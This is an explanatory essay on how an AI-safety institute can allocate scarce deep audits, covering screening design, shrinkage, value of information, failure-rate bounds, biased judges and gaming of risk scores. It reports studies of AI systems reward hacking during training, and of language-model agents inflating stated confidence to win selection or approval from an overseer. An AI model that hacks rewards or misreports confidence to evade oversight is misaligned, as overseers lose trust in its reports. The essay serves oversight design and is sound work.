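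The consequence of detecting a hack mattered just as much. When a detected hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46%, no better than the 42% from checking eight random groups. With a heavier penalty, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes cut hacking to 0.04%. The ordinary failure reward only stops training from reinforcing a detected hack, whereas the heavier penalty pushes the model away from it.

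Li and colleagues also used each run's starting point to calculate whether training would, on balance, encourage or discourage hacks. Their predictions were correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 predictions they had recorded in advance. Targeting failed when the budget covered only 10% of passing answers, leaving hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, but it worked at 20%.

The targeted checks examined riskier groups, so these results don't cleanly separate the value of a check from the risk of what it examines. Early in training, 55% to 63% of targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of random ones. The experiments used two small models for short periods and assumed that the stronger test was always right. They compared checks made during training, and nobody has yet run the equivalent comparison on an institute's choice of systems.

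### When a follow-up would change little

All these calculations for an institute use a prior. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, offer a measure that doesn't need one, the A-value. They consider a planner who has one study of a policy and can decide now or pay for another study first. The planner chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss compared with someone who knows the policy's true effect. The A-value is the highest price at which the second study is still worth buying under that rule.

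The A-value rises as the evidence gets closer to a tie between adopting and rejecting the policy. For evidence of a given statistical strength, it is also proportional to the standard error, because mistakes can be larger when a study is less precise. A funder with a limited budget ranks the studies by A-value divided by cost.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied this to 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each follow-up would be as precise as the original study. They converted the A-values into dollars for a $10 million programme whose benefits last a year. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value. If a follow-up cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three of the programmes.

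Ranking the programmes by weakness of evidence alone, or by standard error alone, gives a different order from ranking them by A-value. The ten programmes with the highest A-values included eight of the ten with the weakest evidence of any effect, but only five of the ten with the largest standard errors. A study in Rwanda had one of the largest standard errors, at 11.1, but its estimate was so far from zero that a follow-up was worth only about $1,300.

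Only five of the top ten studies by A-value were also among the ten most valuable follow-ups according to empirical Bayes. The rankings differed most clearly on a study in Nepal, which had the highest A-value, about $6.8 million, but came near the bottom of the empirical Bayes ranking. It estimated that a transfer of $100 reduced monthly consumption by $3.90, with a standard error of $37.30. Judging from the other programmes, effects average about $3.00 with a standard deviation of $2.10, so shrinkage put 99.7% of the weight on that average. Another study with the same standard error would hardly move the estimate, let alone reverse the decision.

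Even under that prior, the formula for audits gives a perfect study in Nepal a value of about $0.07 a month per $100 transferred, or nearly $90,000 for the whole programme. Uncertainty therefore makes an audit valuable only if the audit can resolve it. In the 100-system example, repeating the rough test on the uncertain system would be worth 0.14, less than a tenth of the value of a perfect audit.

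Simulations by Epanomeritakis and Viviano favoured the A-value over empirical Bayes. But the simulations treated the 42 original estimates as the true effects. Noise had spread those estimates out, so this choice put any method that shrinks estimates at a disadvantage. An auditor with a comparable group of systems has good reason to use the prior, while the A-value suits a system so unusual that no group average seems relevant.

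### Does this reward poor documentation?

A developer could object that value-of-information ranking spends public money on companies that didn't test their systems properly. If a free audit helps a developer find faults or reassure customers, careful companies subsidise careless ones, and all developers have less reason to test. This objection is weaker if developers don't want to be audited. A developer that expects an audit to bring delays and bad publicity would see the extra attention as a penalty for poor records.

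Ranking by corrected score gives a developer with something to hide more reason to avoid good testing. Suppose a system has a true risk of 80. After the good test, its corrected score would almost certainly be high enough for an audit. If the developer allowed only the rough test, the chance of an audit after shrinkage would fall to 14%. Under value-of-information ranking, the chance of an audit after the rough test would be 66%, and after the good test the institute would usually restrict the system without an audit. Poor testing would still help the developer under value-of-information ranking, but much less.

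The threat of an audit may also be too weak to keep developers honest. In the model of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), agents report their own type to someone who can check only some of the reports. If the audit budget falls below a certain level, every agent claims to be the highest type.

The institute could instead make the developer that saved money on testing pay for better measurement, either by charging a fee or by restricting the system until the developer provides adequate evidence. If the roughly tested system then had the good test and its corrected score stayed at 60, the value of a perfect audit would fall from 1.61 to about 0.27, and the institute could use its audit elsewhere.

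Such a demand should not exceed what the decision requires. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that if two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. It adds that comparing them requires judgement, because no single measure captures how informative an evaluation is. By this standard, an institute should not demand a deep audit where a larger routine test would be enough to make the decision. It may also need to treat a small developer with a new kind of system differently from a large one that withheld its records, even if their scores are equally uncertain.

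The institute or an independent tester should choose the test requests, even when the developer pays. A company that chooses its own requests can produce a precise risk score that is far too low, and the formula would then assign little value to checking it. Skilled testers are also scarce, so fees would ease the institute's budget sooner than its staff shortage.

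## How should a cheap screen and a deep audit be combined?

An institute can also pay for better measurement from its audit budget, but each extra test leaves less money for deep audits. It has to split the budget between a screen, which is a cheap test given to many systems, and deep audits of a few of those systems. It must decide how accurate the screen should be, how many systems to audit, how deep the audits should go, and whether the final judgement should use both results.

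### Accuracy, cutoff and depth

The first two choices interact, as in the earlier case of rare failures. Of 100 models, 95 give harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests and the other five to 1%. The institute audits every model that gives at least a set number of harmful answers in the screen.

| Requests per model | Harmful answers needed for an audit | Dangerous models audited, out of 5 | Safe models audited |
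|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 200 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 400 | 1 | 4.9 | 31 |
| 400 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |

With the same test, a lower cutoff reduces misses but wastes more audits on safe models. A more accurate screen can reduce both problems. If the institute increases the screen from 200 requests to 400 and raises the cutoff from one to two, it finds slightly more dangerous models and audits about a third as many safe ones.

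Even a deep audit can't find a dangerous model that the institute didn't send on after the screen, and a shallow audit can also miss dangerous models that it does test. A dangerous model has a 13% chance of giving no harmful answers in an audit of another 200 requests, and practically no chance in one of 2,000. Screening all 100 models with 400 requests each, then testing the ten or so that reach the cutoff with 2,000 more each, takes about 61,000 requests and finds an average of 4.5 of the five dangerous models. Giving every model 2,000 requests would find nearly all five, but would take 200,000 requests.

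### Is it worth re-measuring the poor scores?

In the 100-system example, the auditor could test the twenty roughly tested systems further, until the noise in their scores also fell to 5. All 100 scores would then be equally precise, and the auditor could simply audit the highest-scoring systems.

If each re-measurement uses a fraction c of the resources needed for a deep audit, re-measuring twenty systems leaves enough for 10 − 20c deep audits. To compare designs with different numbers of audits, we can subtract the average risk of 50 from each audited system's true risk and add up the results. The total is 121 for the raw ranking and 148 for shrinkage. It would be 157 for re-measurement if re-measuring used none of the audit budget.

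If each re-measurement takes a tenth of an audit, the twenty use up two audits. The remaining eight audits reach systems with an average true risk of 66.6, for a total of 133. That beats the raw ranking, and still would if each re-measurement took up to about 15% of an audit. But it is worse than shrinkage, which uses no audits. Re-measurement can add at most 9 points to shrinkage's total, while the last of the ten audits adds about 11.5. To beat shrinkage, the twenty re-measurements must therefore take less than about 0.8 of an audit in total, or 4% each.

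The auditor can do better by re-measuring only the ten systems with the highest rough scores. This halves the cost and loses only about one point of the benefit, because the other ten are less likely to be among the riskiest. The break-even cost rises to about 7% of the cost of an audit.

The answer also depends on the aim. The next table assumes that each re-measurement costs a tenth of an audit.

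| Design | Deep audits left | Total true risk above average | Number of the ten riskiest audited | Share of systems above 75 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | 10 | 121 | 5.3 | 7% |
| Shrinkage only | 10 | 148 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Re-measure all twenty | 8 | 133 | 5.9 | 1% |
| Re-measure the ten highest of the twenty | 9 | 144 | 6.3 | 2% |

If the goal is to audit the most total risk, shrinkage alone is best. If the goal is to audit as many of the ten riskiest systems as possible, re-measuring all twenty systems beats shrinkage as long as each re-measurement takes no more than about 8% of the resources of an audit, twice the earlier limit. If the institute mainly fears missing a system with a true risk above 75, re-measuring is far better. It would be worth using up to about 30% of an audit's resources per system, even compared with ranking systems by their chance of exceeding 75.

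### How a second test can make selection worse

Adding a more accurate second test can lower the quality of the final selection. In *Dynamic screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) give the example of a government that can offer preventive treatment to 5% of a population. People's true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a simple test measures them with an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. If the government treats the 5% with the highest scores, their average true risk is 0.925.

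Now suppose the government sends the top 10% to a second test, whose error is at most 0.20, and treats the half with the highest second scores. The average true risk of those treated falls to 0.922. The loss is tiny, but the government also paid for the second test. If it can treat only 3% and gives the second test to the top 6%, the single test is better by a stricter standard. For any given level of risk, a larger share of the people selected by the single test are above that level.

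The government had to lower the first cutoff so that the second test would have people to screen out. The single test admitted nobody with a true risk below 0.78, but the shortlist includes people with risks as low as 0.68. The government then judges everyone on the shortlist by the second score alone, which discards the information in the first scores. Some of those first scores were so high that the person's true risk was almost certainly high too.

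Using both scores solves the problem. Because the errors have fixed limits, anyone with a first score above 1.054 or a second score above 1.004 must have a true risk above 0.804. If the government treats everyone on the shortlist who meets either condition, it still treats 5%, and their average true risk rises to about 0.935. More generally, a decision-maker who keeps the first scores can always ignore the second scores and make the same selection as before, so extra information can't hurt if it is used properly.

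Lagziel and Lehrer prove that, under their assumptions, one test can select better than two, even if the second is very accurate. This happens when the final selection is strict enough, the first test does most of the rejecting, and the second still rejects a meaningful share. If a more accurate second test does most of the rejecting, two tests select better on average than the first test alone. Two tests are also better when the decision-maker accepts most candidates. A long series of tests that each reject only a few candidates approaches perfect selection, even if every test is equally noisy. In an earlier version of the paper, Lagziel and Lehrer (2021) show that requiring two equally good interviewers to agree can produce worse hires than relying on one.

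The reversal doesn't occur in the 100-system example. Suppose all 100 systems have had the good test, and the auditor gives the top twenty a second test of the same quality before choosing ten. The average true risk of the ten rises from 65.7 to 66.2 if the auditor uses only the second score, and to 66.5 if the auditor averages the two. Discarding the first score therefore loses over a third of the gain.

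### Acting without an audit

A deep audit is not always needed before acting. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) studies programmes that give a scarce resource to people or places in need. A statistical model predicts each one's chance of being in need, and the programme can pay to find out exactly whether some of them are. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues call this check "screening", but its cost and accuracy are closer to those of a deep audit.

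They prove that the programme should help the candidates with the highest predicted need without checking them, and check those just below. Suppose a candidate has a predicted chance q of being in need. Helping without a check wastes the resource with probability 1 − q, so a check is worth its cost only if

cost of check < (1 − q) × cost of help

If checking costs a fifth as much as helping, the programme should help directly whenever q is above 80%. Further down the list, need becomes too rare for checking to be worthwhile.

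Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied this to landmine clearance in a Colombian municipality where about 10% of the land units were contaminated and teams could clear 10%. With the best of three prediction models, the share of cleared units that contained explosives rose from 39% without checks to 70% when the programme could check as many units as it could clear. In a second test, which used census data to find people with low incomes, the share of people selected who had low incomes rose from 65% to 80%. Checking the same number at random raised the share only from 35% to 39% in the landmine test and from 60% to 65% in the income test, but those results used a different prediction model.

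The equivalent for an institute would be to restrict the systems that are almost certainly dangerous, if the law allows this without an audit, and to audit the uncertain ones. This agrees with the value-of-information ranking, but it depends on accurate predictions, and the theory assumes that checks never err.

### Dividing tests among kinds of harm

An auditor who examines one model also has to divide the tests among kinds of request. One option is to try a few of each kind and then concentrate on the kinds that look most informative. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) asked when this works for the related task of finding out which of two models people prefer by having them compare the models' answers.

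A two-stage design can help when a few kinds of prompt contain most of the difference between the models. Lee's theory links the speed at which errors disappear to the average squared difference between the models on the prompts tested. If all of the difference came from a kind that made up a tenth of the prompts, testing only that kind would raise this average tenfold. When the difference is spread over many kinds, no way of dividing the judgements does much better in the worst case than dividing them in proportion to each kind's share of the prompts.

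But the tester first has to find the right kind. Lee recommends a first stage of at least 10 × ln m judgements for each of m kinds (23 each for ten kinds), then keeping the best 10% to 30% of kinds. Lee also estimates that detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes about 1,050 judgements, so a first stage of 23 per kind can reveal only large differences. The data Lee examined were mostly of the spread-out type. Lee studied tests of preference, but an auditor looking for harm has the same reason to sample broadly unless earlier results point to a few weak areas.

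### Correcting a biased screen with a few audits

So far we have assumed that the screen is noisy but right on average. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a manager who wants to find the best of several customer-service systems. A language model scores each conversation for about a cent, and a human reviewer can check one for about 20 cents. The model's scores may be biased in favour of some systems.

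Cheap scores alone provably cannot guarantee that a manager chooses the best system, however many scores the manager collects. Two situations can produce the same scores while a different system is best in each, so any method must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Human reviews are therefore necessary, but a simple average of the reviewed cases is misleading if the manager mostly reviews suspicious ones.

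Suppose a judge flags 100 of a model's 1,000 answers as harmful. Half of the flagged answers and 2% of the other 900 are actually harmful, so the true rate is 6.8%. Auditors review all 100 flagged answers and a random tenth of the rest. On average, they find 51.8 harmful answers in 190 reviews, or 27%.

The solution is to record each answer's chance of review and weight the findings by its inverse. Each harmful answer found among the unflagged ones then counts as ten, which gives 50 + 1.8 × 10 = 68 per thousand, the correct rate. Ao and colleagues apply the weights to the differences between the human and automated scores, and add the average difference to the average automated score:

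estimated rate = average judge score + average of (reviewed ÷ chance of review) × (human score − judge score)

Here "reviewed" is 1 if someone reviewed the answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, the correction to the judge's rate of 10% is −3.2 points, which again gives 6.8%. The method works only if every answer has some chance of review. A very low chance makes the estimate noisy, because a few findings then get very large weights. The standard error from this sampling is about 1.3 points when unflagged answers have a 10% chance of review, and about 4.2 points when they have a 1% chance.

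Ao and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic and customer-service data, not safety tests. They also found that one human review can serve several systems if they all handled the same case and the reviewer's verdict doesn't depend on their answers. An institute that sends the same requests to several models could save money if one expert judgement settles what counts as correct.

### Fresh data after selection

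Because of the winner's curse, a score that helped an auditor choose a system is poor evidence of that system's risk. A deep audit on new requests avoids this problem, but only if the auditor leaves the raw score out of the final estimate. Giving the score and the audit's estimate equal weight would keep half of the score's exaggeration.

The auditor can still use the screen in the final judgement by first correcting its score, then weighting the corrected score and the audit result by their precision. This method relies on the prior, so a public report should also give the audit result separately.

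The same problem affects claims about how well an allocation works. In *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, Bae (2026) tested whether programs that look for short routes by generating many solutions and keeping the best would do better if some routing problems got more attempts than others. Three programs appeared to gain 2.2% to 2.6% when Bae used the same stored solutions both to divide the attempts and to measure the benefit. The gain almost disappeared when Bae used half of the solutions to divide the attempts and the other half to measure the benefit, and Bae concluded that the gain was an illusion.

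That conclusion was also wrong. In a November 2026 correction, Bae put the true gain at 1.1% to 1.6%. Reusing the data had exaggerated the gain, but splitting the data had understated it, because half the solutions showed less accurately which problems needed more attempts. When half the routing problems were of an unfamiliar type, two of the programs gained 12% to 14% by either method.

Those larger gains didn't account for the resources needed to get the information used to divide the attempts. In an exploratory test that did, the gains fell to between 3% and 5%. An institute should likewise account for the resources its screen uses before it claims that targeting has improved its audits.

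*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) found a similar trade-off for rules that treat the k highest-scoring people. Designing and evaluating a rule on the same data made it look too good. Predicting each person's outcome from other people's data while keeping the rule unchanged, a common partial remedy, made the exaggeration worse. Designing the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. But the result describes how well the design procedure works on average, and the specific rule built from all the data may do better or worse.

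*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a procedure for people who repeatedly adjust a language model's prompts against a test. The tester freezes the shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly splits the test questions, choosing a winner on one part and scoring it on the other. Resampling the questions shows how uncertain the result is. In the paper's experiments, reporting the winner's original score could overstate its performance enough to change which version someone would deploy.

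Deep audits make this easier for an institute, because an audit can use new requests, which leaves the whole screen available for choosing systems. The auditors only have to make sure that no audit request repeats or closely paraphrases one from the screen.

### What a clean screen shows

Most systems that fail rarely will come through a screen without a single harmful answer. If a system's true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

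(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean requests the bound is 1.5%, and after 2,000 it is 0.15%. For very small tests the rule slightly overestimates the bound. With 13 clean requests, it gives 23%, while the exact bound is 21%.

The bound doesn't use information about other systems, so it can be much more conservative than a Bayesian estimate. In the rare-failure case, 200 clean requests can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. But only five of the 100 models are dangerous, and most of those would have failed at least once, so fewer than 1% of the models with a clean screen are dangerous. An institute that trusts its prior can use the Bayesian estimate to allocate audits, but the bound is safer for telling the public what a test has established.

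The bound is too low when requests are related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 520 requests in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, this leaves the equivalent of about 274 independent requests, and the bound roughly doubles from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the grouping for formal reports.

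The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers may write prompts more like those in the tests, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

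### When the harm is rare

The value of a clean result depends on the failure rate the auditor needs to rule out. Kaur calculated both the chance that a dangerous system passes a test without a failure and the number of requests needed for stronger conclusions. The last column gives the number of requests that, if none produced a failure, would cut the odds of the stated rate against half that rate by a factor of ten.

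| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of no failures in 520 requests | Requests needed to cut that chance to 5% | Requests needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean test of 520 requests is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight public tests that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. If developers can run at most 100,000 independent requests, a clean result can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests, but does not claim that any particular harm is that rare.

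Kaur also compares a clean test with a single failure. For deciding whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 requests is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. Both results favour 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five failures. For deciding whether a model can produce a certain dangerous output at all, one failure that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive, while a clean test is very weak evidence that it can't.

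Skilled red teams can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, and two independent failures divide them by 81. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures would lower the odds less than a single failure does at the 10% rate. These rates are illustrative. To estimate how often a team succeeds against dangerous models, an institute would have to try the team on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a check.

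A tester who sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply has made one attempt, not 100. Repeating it independently means starting again, ideally with a different tester. Kaur also discusses the published results for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so we can't tell from these numbers what share of individual responses was harmful.

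### The design in order

This sequence combines the results above with the earlier rules for shrinkage and the value of information, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI audits.

1. Decide what the audits are for, what level of risk counts as dangerous and which actions are possible without an audit.
2. Screen every system with enough independent requests to detect the failure rate that matters, and keep a separate set of requests for the audits.
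3. Shrink the scores and record the uncertainty that remains for each system.
4. Re-measure the poorly tested systems that could still prove dangerous, if this costs less than the audits it displaces are worth.
5. Act at once on systems so likely to be dangerous that an audit wouldn't change the decision, where the law allows it.
6. Rank the other systems by the value of an audit divided by its cost, and give those left over a small, recorded chance of an audit.
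7. Audit the chosen systems on fresh requests, with enough independent trials or campaigns to support the intended conclusion.
8. Combine the audit result with the corrected screen score to make the decision, but report the audit result separately, with the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound.
9. Use the audit results, weighted by each system's chance of selection, to correct the screen and the prior before the next round.

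## What if the scores are biased, correlated or gamed?

The last step in that sequence, correcting the screen with audit results, is necessary because shrinkage can't detect every kind of error. The formula assumes that each score's error averages zero whatever the system's true risk, and that errors in different scores are unrelated. The noise in the 100-system example was designed to meet both conditions. Real risk scores often meet neither, and a developer who knows how an institute allocates audits may be able to lower a score.

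A bias that is the same for every system does limited damage. If every score is 8 points too low, the group mean and every corrected score are also 8 points too low. The order doesn't change, so the same ten systems get audits. But an institute that restricts systems with corrected scores above 65 would restrict only those with an expected true risk above 73.

Systematic error that varies between systems is worse, because empirical Bayes counts it as real differences in risk. Suppose all 100 systems get the good test, and their scores also contain systematic errors with a standard deviation of 5, unrelated to true risk. The variance of the scores is 150, with 100 from true risk, 25 from noise and 25 from systematic error. The auditor knows only about the noise, so subtracts 25 and calculates a reliability of 125/150, or 0.83. The correct figure is 100/150, or 0.67. The ten highest scores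 average 71.5, which the auditor shrinks to 67.9, but those systems' true risk averages 64.3. Even if longer tests removed all the noise, a fifth of the scores' variance would still be error, and the auditor would see no reason to shrink them.

### The effect of a capped computing budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured a systematic error in tests of AI agents. The error tends to be larger for newer models. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs and reading the results. Testers usually cap the tokens, or short pieces of text, that an agent can use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when researchers raised the cap.

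The number of tokens an agent needs generally rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and the test records them as failures. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the cap reached at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a cap below 30 million.

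AISI summarises these results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent, weaker model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. An auditor who tested a frontier model with the low cap and the weaker model with the high cap would wrongly rank the weaker model higher, at about 4 hours compared with 2.

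If every model has the same low cap, the models may still be ranked in the right order, but the newest models' scores will tend to be furthest below their real ability. Shrinkage would then lower those high scores further, when they should be raised. An institute relying on low-cap tests might also wait too long between audits, because it would expect slower progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with the high cap.

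No single correction would suit every score. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Newer models also did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The results also depend on how testers let agents use the extra tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind the findings, agents could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, so an attacker who gets only one try might achieve less.

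A more reliable approach is to raise the token cap until a model stops solving harder tasks, and AISI is trying to define minimum budgets this way. But a cap of 50 million tokens can cost up to 20 times as much per task as a cap of 2.5 million, and it is not yet known whether cheaper runs can predict the result. An auditor with limited resources could run a random sample of tasks at the high cap for each model, which would add noise but reduce systematic error.

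### When one mistake raises a whole group of scores

Errors can also be correlated. Suppose all 100 systems get the good test, but twenty come from one developer whose answer format causes the judge to score each of them 15 points too high. The twenty are no more dangerous than the rest, yet they get about 6.8 of the ten audits instead of two. The average true risk of the ten chosen systems falls from 65.7 to 62.7.

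Shrinking every score towards the overall mean doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order. Shrinking each score towards its developer's average would help, but it would hide any real difference if that developer's systems were more dangerous. You can't tell from the scores whether a difference between developers is real or due to bias.

Deep audits can reveal a shared bias if they don't use the judge that produced the scores. The chosen systems from this developer would have an average corrected score of about 73 and an average true risk of about 60. After two accurate audits, the auditor would see a gap of about 14 points between the scores and the audit results, whereas chance would typically produce a gap of about 3. The auditor could then correct the developer's other scores and reallocate the remaining audits. So when one developer, judge or set of prompts accounts for much of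 the top ten, the auditor should audit two of those systems first and wait for the results.

Using several judges in the screen helps less than one might expect from their number. Kaur's correction for groups of similar requests also applies to judges whose errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of judges provides no more information than two independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a test in which nine model judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) argues that models can agree because they share a bias or a memorised shortcut.

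One reviewer of a different kind may therefore help more than many similar ones. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. If reviewers built from the same components share blind spots that cover more than 1% of faults, no number of them can match that. The 1% is optimistic, though, because even different kinds of reviewers may overlook the same difficult cases.

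*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that using a judge's error rate on one agent to correct the scores of others can fail, because the rate can depend on the records of an agent's actions that the judge reads. The paper recommends giving each agent a range of possible ranks, and correcting scores only where earlier checks cover the kind of record in question. The procedure has not yet been tested with live judges.

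### When ranking is worse than choosing at random

Noise alone can make a ranking nearly useless, but on average it can't make the ranking worse than random selection. Only a systematic error large enough to reverse the order of real risks can do that.

A supervisor who uses AI models' stated confidence to decide which answers to check could easily face such an error. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and claims 70% confidence in every answer, while another is right 30% of the time and claims 90%. If both give the same number of answers and the supervisor checks the least confident first, every check goes to the better model until its answers run out. Those checks find errors 40% of the time, while random checks would find them 55% of the time. Checking by confidence finds fewer errors than random checking at every budget short of checking everything. This happens because the second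 model is overconfident by 50 points more than the first, which is larger than the 30-point difference in their accuracy. If both were overconfident by the same amount, the ranking would correctly send checks to the worse model first.

The numbers are invented, but real models differ by similar amounts. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), eight models answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images. Their accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%. All were overconfident on average, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 59.6 points for the others, but more confident answers were still generally more accurate. Confidence can therefore help rank one model's answers but be misleading when answers from several models are ranked together.

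The size of the budget can also decide whether a ranking beats random selection. Suppose ten of 100 systems are dangerous, and four of them have the highest scores and six the lowest. With ten audits, the ranking finds four dangerous systems and random selection finds one on average. With fifty audits, the ranking still finds only four, but random selection finds five on average. False alarms, in contrast, do more harm when the budget is small. If a faulty judge puts ten harmless systems at the top of the ranking, ten audits find no dangerous systems, while a larger budget also covers systems ranked below those ten.

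Rankings often work. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) tested a method that uses a second model to estimate how confident an agent should be in each action. Researchers inserted an error into each task and allowed one check. Using the second model's confidence to choose which action to check led to a repair 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for random checks. In a separate experiment, agents were shown the confidence figures, which were no better than chance on one set of tasks. Before relying on a ranking, an auditor would have to find out whether its scores are better than chance for the systems being audited.

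An auditor with a flexible budget can limit missed errors without trusting the scores. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that chooses, as AI decisions arrive, which ones an expert should review. It keeps the share of errors that go unreviewed close to a chosen limit, however poor the confidence scores are. This guarantee assumes that the expert is always right. The method also doesn't cap the number of reviews, so an institute with a fixed number of audits could not use it without changes.

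### Lowering the score without lowering the risk

Developers who know the cutoff have a reason to lower their scores without lowering the risk. Suppose half the developers in the 100-system example lower their scores by 10 points, perhaps by training their systems on requests like those in the test. If every system gets the good test, the honest half would receive about 8.4 of the ten audits, although both halves are equally dangerous. The average true risk of the ten chosen systems would fall only from 65.7 to 64.4, so an institute that tracked only this average might not notice the gaming.

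If every developer could take off the same amount, the institute could lower its cutoff to match. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a similar case, in which an overseer decides whether an AI agent may act alone. The agent reports a chance of success r when the true chance is p. In one version of the model, it tries to maximise

−β(r − p)² + γq(r)

where q(r) is the chance of approval, γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight on honest reporting. If the overseer approves every report above a cutoff, an agent below it will exaggerate as long as the gap is smaller than √(γ/β). When γ/β is 0.01, the gap is 10 percentage points. An overseer who wants to approve only agents with a true chance of at least 80% should therefore demand a report of 90%. This works only if the overseer knows γ/β and it is the same for every agent.

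Language models respond to such incentives. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents systematically inflated their stated confidence when it determined which of them were selected. They inflated it much less when they had help calculating their payoffs under rules that rewarded accurate reports.

Penalties can also discourage false reports, if people who make favourable ones face a high enough chance of an audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* models applicants for benefits or credit, who know the chance of an audit for each possible report. An audit always exposes a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment the applicant claimed. In one example, a low report earns 1 and a high report earns 2, but an applicant caught making a false high report pays 4. With an audit chance of p, lying is worth 2 − 4p and honesty is worth 1, so honesty is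 better when

p > (2 − 1)/4 = 1/4

Low applicants all lie when the audit chance is below one quarter and stop lying once it rises above that. At exactly one quarter they are indifferent, and the model assumes they then do whatever is worst for the auditor, so the auditor has to keep the chance slightly above the threshold. Larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. Under the model's assumptions, changing the audit chances after seeing the reports is no better than announcing them in advance.

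For AI developers, the favourable report is a low risk score. If a false low score saves a developer $10 million in delays and the penalty is $40 million, the institute would have to audit more than a quarter of low-scoring systems to deter cheating. With a penalty of $200 million, the threshold falls to 5%. If audits expose only half of the false scores, both thresholds double. An institute that audits only high scorers gives developers no reason to fear reporting a false low score. Applying the model to AI audits is an inference, since it concerns fraud and nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers.

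Developers can also make real improvements only where auditors are looking. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor who publishes statistics on several kinds of harm. To protect the privacy of people in the data, the auditor adds noise to each statistic, with less noise where accuracy matters more. The developer sees how accurate each statistic will be and how the auditor has divided follow-up investigations among the harms, then chooses which harms to reduce. It wants to lower its exposure to the audit at little cost, and it cannot tamper with the statistics.

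In the worked example, three kinds of harm start at 1 each, but society cares three times as much about the first, so it has triple weight in the total harm below.

| Auditor's attention | First harm after the developer responds | Each of the other two | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three | 0.838 | 0.838 | 4.19 |
| Mostly on the first | 0.687 | 0.952 | 3.97 |

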